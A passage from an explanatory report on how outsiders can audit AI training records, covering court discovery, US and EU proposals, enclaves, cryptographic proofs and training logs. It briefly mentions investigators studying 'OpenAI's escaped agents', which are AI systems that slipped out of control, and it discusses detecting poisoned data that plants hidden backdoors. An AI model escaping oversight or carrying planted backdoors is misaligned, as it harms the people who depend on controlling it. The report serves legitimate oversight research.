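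European courts usually order much less disclosure. That will change somewhat under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who shows a plausible claim for injury or damage can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a medical AI misread scans, its training records could be relevant evidence, although judges must protect trade secrets.

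### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The newspapers also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

The newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it held. It later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to the case. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She held that even conversations that did not reproduce an article could be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use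 defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the argument that Wang had to choose the least intrusive option.

The newspapers could learn things from a complete sample that a keyword search would miss. If ChatGPT paraphrased newspaper articles in one conversation in a million, 20 million conversations should include about 20 examples, while a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including one. The newspapers could also estimate how often people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news. But lawyers for one side may then read conversations from people who have no connection with the dispute.

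The logs record how people used the model. They count as training records only if OpenAI also trained on them, which it may do with consumer chats unless users opt out. An auditor could use them to find a strange behaviour and measure how common it is, but would need other records to trace its cause.

### Why the findings rarely become public

A protective order, the court's rules for handling confidential evidence, usually governs these inspections. It can restrict the most sensitive material to outside lawyers and approved experts, so an author may never learn exactly what her own lawyer found in the data. Lawyers file under seal any documents that quote the material. Anyone who breaks the order can be penalised for contempt of court. Many cases also settle before trial.

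The Commission uses a similar technique in its own cases. A company facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the company.

Findings become public when a judge needs them to explain a decision. In the June 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books, the judge wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The later settlement made more information public, because authors had to know whether their books qualified before they could claim money. Its administrators published a searchable list of the works it covered. The list worked as a membership check for books Anthropic had downloaded, but it did not cover everything the company had trained on.

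Judges can also refuse to keep documents secret. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to hide large parts of documents about its use of pirated books, concluding that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect itself from competitors.

### Proposals in the United States

The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would let copyright holders demand training records without filing a lawsuit. A copyright holder who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could ask a court clerk to subpoena the developer for copies of the works it used, or for records that identify them with certainty. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

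The bill would cover individual records, but only those containing the applicant's own work. In effect, it would create a legally enforceable check of whether that work is in the training data. An index like infini-gram's would make the check practical, but the applicant would still depend on the developer's answer. An auditor investigating a model's behaviour would gain little, because the bill does not cover requests to see other people's works.

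Three broader proposals on frontier AI, the most capable models, were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how close they would bring officials to the records:

| Proposal | Main feature | Would it reach individual records? |
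|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not through evaluation alone |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Only if the regulator made records a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Possibly, if the evaluators' access rights include training data |

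Officials' power to evaluate a model does not necessarily let them see its training data, as the EU's rules show. The SAFE AI Act could also expose training records through discovery in lawsuits, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

### European calls for lists of works

In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling on AI developers to provide an itemised list of the copyrighted works they had trained on. French senators had already introduced a bill under which courts would presume that a developer had used a work if there were signs of it, unless the developer proved otherwise.

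An itemised list would identify individual records without showing their contents. A photographer could learn that a picture was in the data, and a researcher could download the listed pages that are still online. But almost every web page contains copyrighted text, so a list for a model like Olmo 3 could have billions of entries. At 100 bytes per web address, a list of 5.9 billion documents would take up about 590 gigabytes, so people would need a search tool to use it.

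A complete list would also reveal much more about how the developer selected its data than the current public summary does. Margoni and King argue that naming datasets rarely exposes the selection method, because many different filters could produce similar results. Their argument relies partly on the summary being general, so it applies less strongly to a list of every work. A developer could lodge the list with a regulator and let rightsholders search it for their works, without publishing the selection.

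### The right that researchers have over online platforms

The AI Act gives academic researchers no right to apply for training records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets them apply for data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The Commission brought the detailed procedure into force in October 2025.

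A researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for these platforms. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interests in the work, discloses the funding and can protect the data. The project must study risks to society in the EU, such as effects on elections or minors, or how well the platform reduces them. Approved applicants, called vetted researchers, must publish their results free of charge. The AI Act's confidentiality rules and US protective orders don't require inspectors to do this.

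The coordinator then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way of meeting the request, and the coordinator decides.

This right already applies to individual records, such as posts, recommendations or moderation decisions. Whether it could apply to a chatbot's training data depends on which services the law covers and on the purpose of the research. Margoni and King note that ChatGPT's search function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU between October 2024 and March 2025, just below the threshold. OpenAI later reported about 120 million. Even when a service reaches the threshold, the Commission must still formally designate it.

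Once that happened, a researcher studying whether a chatbot's sycophancy misleads voters could argue that the chatbot's preference pairs are necessary evidence. The company would probably reply that Article 40 covers how its service operates, not how it built the model. Journalists and commercial evaluators could not use this route. The law gives researchers outside universities a right only to data that is already public on the platform.

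## Letting auditors use records without receiving a copy

The lawyers who searched OpenAI's training data at its offices could read the records but could not take them away. This is a form of supervised access, in which an auditor works on records inside an environment that the developer or a third party controls, and takes out only approved results. Supervised access avoids many of the privacy, copyright and confidentiality problems of handing over a dataset. But the developer keeps the data, so the auditor needs some way to check that nothing is missing.

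### Running the auditor's code for them

In the strictest version, the auditor never sees a real record. The developer runs the auditor's code and sends back the answer. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, makes open-source software for this called PySyft. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, which hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. It had five steps:

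1. The evaluator received mock data, meaning invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real documents.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

The question was whether the data covered certain biological agents. The team used a soil bacterium and two common viruses as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. It already knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure what the search missed:

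| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (the bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

In a real audit, nobody would have that list of relevant documents, so an evaluator who can't read the data would not notice that the search had missed 40% of them. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to first measure a search program's accuracy on their own data. It also suggests developers release a few records so the evaluator can see what is going wrong.

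OpenMined had earlier used PySyft on social media. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and campaigners against online extremism, wanted outsiders to be able to study recommendation algorithms. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion as the first use of such a tool for outside research on social media. LinkedIn also took part and made about 70 million rows of data available for remote queries, according to OpenDP, which develops differential privacy software.

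A series of answers can leak a record even when each answer looks harmless. An auditor could ask whether the first letter of a document comes before N, then halve the remaining alphabet with each new question. That takes five questions per letter, so 500 yes-or-no answers would spell out a sentence of 100 letters. A reviewer would probably spot a program that runs these queries, but a program that crashes only when a certain name appears in the data leaks the same kind of information. The LinkedIn trial added differential privacy to its answers, which limits how much a series of questions can reveal about any one person.

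### Reading records in a controlled environment

An auditor who doesn't know what to search for has to read some records. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a long-standing arrangement for this, the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Vetted researchers enter without electronic devices, analyse sensitive data on a secure computer, and submit their code to staff. They leave without their results, and if the project passes review, the staff run the code and send them the output.

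For an AI audit, the developer would put the records, a search index and perhaps the model's weights in the room. The auditor would bring questions and code, and leave with notes and any tables the reviewer had approved. A remote desktop that blocks copying and downloading serves the same purpose without travel, though it cannot stop someone photographing the screen.

A reviewer can stop an auditor from taking a file away, but not from remembering what it contains. Comparing approved tables can also reveal information about a person, so the reviewer has to check each new table against every earlier one.

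When an audit takes place in a company's own office, the reviewer who decides what information may leave is an employee of the company under audit. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A neutral host would be better, but OpenMined points out that one is hard to find, because organisations that know an industry well enough to protect its data usually belong to it.

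There are no settled rules for this kind of access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) calls for outside evaluators to have controlled access to the history of a model's training data, and notes that AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's international guidelines. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared names for levels of access and common security controls, such as giving each person only the permissions their task requires. It also warns against letting security concerns block evaluations that are critical to safety.

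### Hardware that keeps both sides out

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. Two organisations that don't trust each other can use one to run a calculation on data that neither shows the other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how:

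1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into it, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check a signature.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer and signs the result. Changing the software changes its fingerprint.
3. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to, then sends its data through an encrypted connection.
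4. Each side reviews the code that will run on the data. The enclave runs it only if both approve, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

When the code itself is secret, the enclave can hide parts of it from the other side while checking that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

In a data audit, the developer would load its records into the system, and the auditor would load its code and test questions. The auditor would not see the records, and the developer would not see the questions or be able to change the code after approving it. The system would still release the agreed answer, which can leak as much information as an answer from any other system.

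Nobody appears to have used an enclave to audit a commercial model's training records, but there have been two trials of enclaves for testing models. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a trial using a small public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public biology questions in place of secret ones. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including little more than one minute of computing time. In the 2026 trial, which used real secrets, the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

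The 2026 trial still required a lot of trust in Google. The team could not rewrite the model to use only open-source components, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code. Google's services also signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists side channels, which leak information through signs such as timing, among the known flaws of enclaves.

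A language model can also read the records inside an enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents working code that puts an openly available language model inside an enclave, where it processes private data using commands both sides have agreed on. The model could read a million example answers and report how many give a certain kind of advice. Its mistakes would be hard to catch, though, if no person is allowed to look at the records.

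Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of special hardware to prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer publishes a fingerprint of its dataset and another of its model's weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on the dataset and weights, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct.

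Proving every training step would give an auditor exactly what they want, but it is far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image classifier, so a run of 18,000 steps would take about six months. The paper's own method proves only how a finished model performs on texts the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. The auditor learns for certain how the model performs on those texts, but nothing about which records it trained on.

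### A worked audit

These arrangements can work together. Suppose a tenants' charity complains that a chatbot tells renters to accept unfair deductions from their deposits, and the developer agrees to an outside audit.

The auditor writes a test set of 300 questions from renters with strong claims to their deposits and 100 questions about other disputes, such as faulty goods. The auditor holds back 100 of the deposit questions so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The chatbot recommends giving in on 62% of the remaining deposit questions and 8% of the others. The developer runs the same questions on older checkpoints. On the deposit questions, the rate is 9% after pretraining and 58% after the model has learned from a million example answers, so the auditor concentrates on those answers.

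A search for "deposit" finds 31,000 example answers, most of them harmless. The auditor writes a program that gives every example answer an influence score for the behaviour, tests it on 50 mock records and submits it. The developer runs it, ranks the answers by score and returns only how many of the top 2,000 came from each supplier. One supplier wrote 2% of the example answers, so by chance it would have about 40 in the top 2,000, but it has 1,300.

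That supplier's answers might rank highly for every behaviour simply because they have large gradients. To check, the auditor asks for the same ranking for an unrelated behaviour, giving cooking advice, and finds only 35 of the supplier's answers in it.

**Redacted examples.** The auditor reads 120 of the supplier's answers in a remote environment, half from the top of the ranking and half chosen at random. Software has removed names, addresses and sums of money, and replaced every company name with the same blank. When the auditor asks for numbered labels instead, "Company 1" appears in most of the high-ranking answers. Company 1 is a letting agency whose help desk wrote replies on behalf of landlords. The supplier had sold 9,000 of these replies as general advice on renting.

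**Retraining test.** Repeating the chatbot's post-training would cost too much, so the developer uses a smaller model from the same family. It trains three versions, each three times with different random seeds, and tests them on the 100 questions the auditor kept back:

| Example answers used | Advice to give in (three runs) |
|---|---|
| All | 47%, 52%, 55% |
| All except the 9,000 help-desk replies | 11%, 13%, 18% |
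| All except 9,000 chosen at random | 49%, 50%, 54% |

The gap between the versions is much larger than the variation between runs, so the replies caused most of the behaviour in the smaller model. This is good evidence, but not proof, that they did the same in the chatbot. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential records differ from one model to another, which is a reason to remove the whole group of replies rather than only the highest-scoring ones. The developer can confirm the result when it next repeats post-training for its own purposes.

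The auditor leaves with counts, test results and notes on 120 redacted answers, but the developer supplied every record and ran every program. If the developer had deleted the help-desk replies before the audit began, the ranking would have put other records at the top. The retraining test might have revealed the problem, because a model trained on the remaining records would not have learned the habit. The auditor could then have suspected missing records, but a reward rule or a difference between the two models could equally have explained the result.

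### Proof-of-Training-Data

Testing the finished model for traces of a missing record doesn't settle whether the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a test is convincing only if it rarely gives a false alarm. Measuring the false alarm rate would require models known not to have trained on the record, and nobody outside the developer can produce those for a large model. The exception is a record in which someone planted a random string before training. If the model assigns that string a much higher probability than thousands of similar strings that nobody used, chance is a poor explanation. A publisher or supplier could plant such a string, but an auditor who arrives after training cannot.

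Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), propose that the developer prove its account of the data instead. They call any method for this a Proof-of-Training-Data protocol. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the whole run, containing the training records in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then checks whether the transcript is genuine.

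The verifier can check a segment by starting from one checkpoint, training on the records listed for that segment, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because hardware introduces random variation. Re-running every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add checks that need less computation and cover every segment.

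A dishonest developer might look for a different set of records that leads to the same final weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that this would make a model seem to have both trained and not trained on the same records. To prevent this, the protocol computes a fingerprint of every record and combines these fingerprints into one number, the seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the records. Changing one character in one record produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit the checkpoints.

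**Testing for recent memory.** A model predicts a record unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets. For a record *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the protocol measures

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out records − loss on *d*

In an honest run, this measure jumps at the first checkpoint after the record's segment. It also shows whether the developer skipped records that it claims to have used. The verifier finds the jump size that 90% of held-out records exceed, and counts how many of the segment's records fall below that threshold. Skipped records behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them will fall below it. If the developer skipped half of the segment, at least 5% of the segment's records should fall below the threshold. If only 0.5% do, the developer can have skipped at most about a twentieth of the segment.

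The verifier also checks how much the weights changed between checkpoints. An unexpectedly large change suggests undeclared data or a checkpoint from another training run.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million weights and 18 checkpoints. The checks on memory and order used 1% of the records and took 1.3% as much computation as the training. Re-running one suspicious segment adds nearly 6%.

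The protocol detected when a developer spliced two training runs together or invented checkpoints by averaging real ones. It could distinguish an honestly reported segment from one with 5% of its records missing. It also detected when the developer secretly added 50% more text to a segment, or 5% more text of a different kind (computer code).

The protocol misses small additions, including the most worrying ones. Five per cent of one segment is about 0.3% of all the training data, roughly 1,700 times the share of poisoned text that was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Choi and colleagues say that the protocol cannot yet detect planted backdoors or copyright violations. It also cannot detect small direct edits to the weights, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit to rollouts that don't exist yet.

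The verifier also has to see the records, weights and code. The protocol could run inside a controlled environment, because the developer could hand over only fingerprints at the start and show the matching files later, on a secure computer. Choi and colleagues left to future work the problem of adapting the protocol to data the verifier can't see.

### Recording the training as it happens

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concludes that the developer has to commit to its data before training, because nobody can reliably establish the facts afterwards. Two 2026 proposals go further and keep a record throughout the training run.

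*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs beside the training and logs every update to the weights. For each update, it stores fingerprints of the weights before and after, and of the records used. It signs each entry together with the one before, so nobody can remove or insert an entry without breaking the chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared records produce the declared change.

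If a developer slips undeclared records into *k* updates, the chance that at least one of those updates is repeated is 1 − 0.99^*k*. For 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates, the chance is 92%, which would make this the first check able to find an attack of that size in the transcript alone. If all 250 went into one update, the chance would be only 1%, though the model might then not learn the behaviour. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly across the run and detected additions that the 2023 protocol missed.

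Training a model with 2 billion weights took up to 19% longer with the log. The system's weak point is that the program keeping the log runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter this program because its code is deliberately scrambled. They also describe a slower version that relies on cryptographic proof instead.

The sample-level log that Chen and colleagues proposed in January 2026 instead tracks what happened to individual records. It stores each record's role, the times it was used, and influence scores calculated with the TracIn method at chosen checkpoints. A person identified only by a code could look up their own entry. In a trial with brain scans, the log showed that one participant's data had supported the model's predictions for 22 other people and worked against its predictions for 36 others.

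To protect the log, the system pairs up the fingerprints of its entries, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes on a blockchain. The developer can later prove that an entry is in the log by revealing one fingerprint from each level. For a log of 5.9 billion entries, that means revealing 33 short fingerprints, none of which shows anyone else's record.

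On a small image classifier, the log added less than 2% to the training time and took up 1.2 gigabytes for 60,000 images used 100 times each, or about 200 bytes per use. At that rate, one pass over 5.9 billion documents would need about 1.2 terabytes, which is little storage for a large developer. Calculating the influence scores is the slow part. It helped make each round of training on the medical data 2.5 to 2.9 times as long, and it takes longer for larger models. A developer could leave the scores out and calculate them only if an audit needs them.

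Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still switch off the recording before the fingerprint is public. The log proves that nobody has changed its entries, but not that they are complete. Combining it with *Training Witnesses* would cover more, since one system checks the updates and the other makes them searchable by record. Neither would show whether a reward was fair.

### Cost, cooperation and independence

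Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, now take the most effort in the enclave trials. If every query took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, an audit with 60 queries would require both sides to meet for 28 hours. Approving categories of queries in advance, such as counts by supplier, would save much of that time, but would cover only the questions that somebody foresaw.

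Logging shifts the computing work to the developer. If the overhead stayed at 19% for a model like the larger Olmo 3, its 47 days of pretraining would grow by about nine days. Logging only the nine days of post-training would add less than two days. That would be a sensible place to start, since a small number of post-training records can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It would miss anything planted in the web text, however.

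Every arrangement so far has depended on the developer's cooperation. A company can reject a query or take weeks to approve it. It also reads the query's code and so learns what the auditor suspects, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare. If the query runs in an enclave, whoever hosts the enclave can turn it off. Publishing a fingerprint of the dataset before training would limit what a company could change after reading a query, and listing rejected queries in the audit report would make refusals visible. A regulator could go further by hiding its queries from the company, as the European Commission can already do when it tests a model.

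The people building these tools often have ties to the companies they would help to audit. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter, and philanthropic funding for the recent work. Half of the 30 people who wrote *Double Blind Evals* list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. That is natural for a trial that needed Google's engineers, and anyone can inspect PySyft's code, whoever paid for it. It is harder to ensure that auditors' judgement is independent. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all of Google's code. That was reasonable in a pilot, but an auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill for the next invitation may find it hard to refuse such terms.
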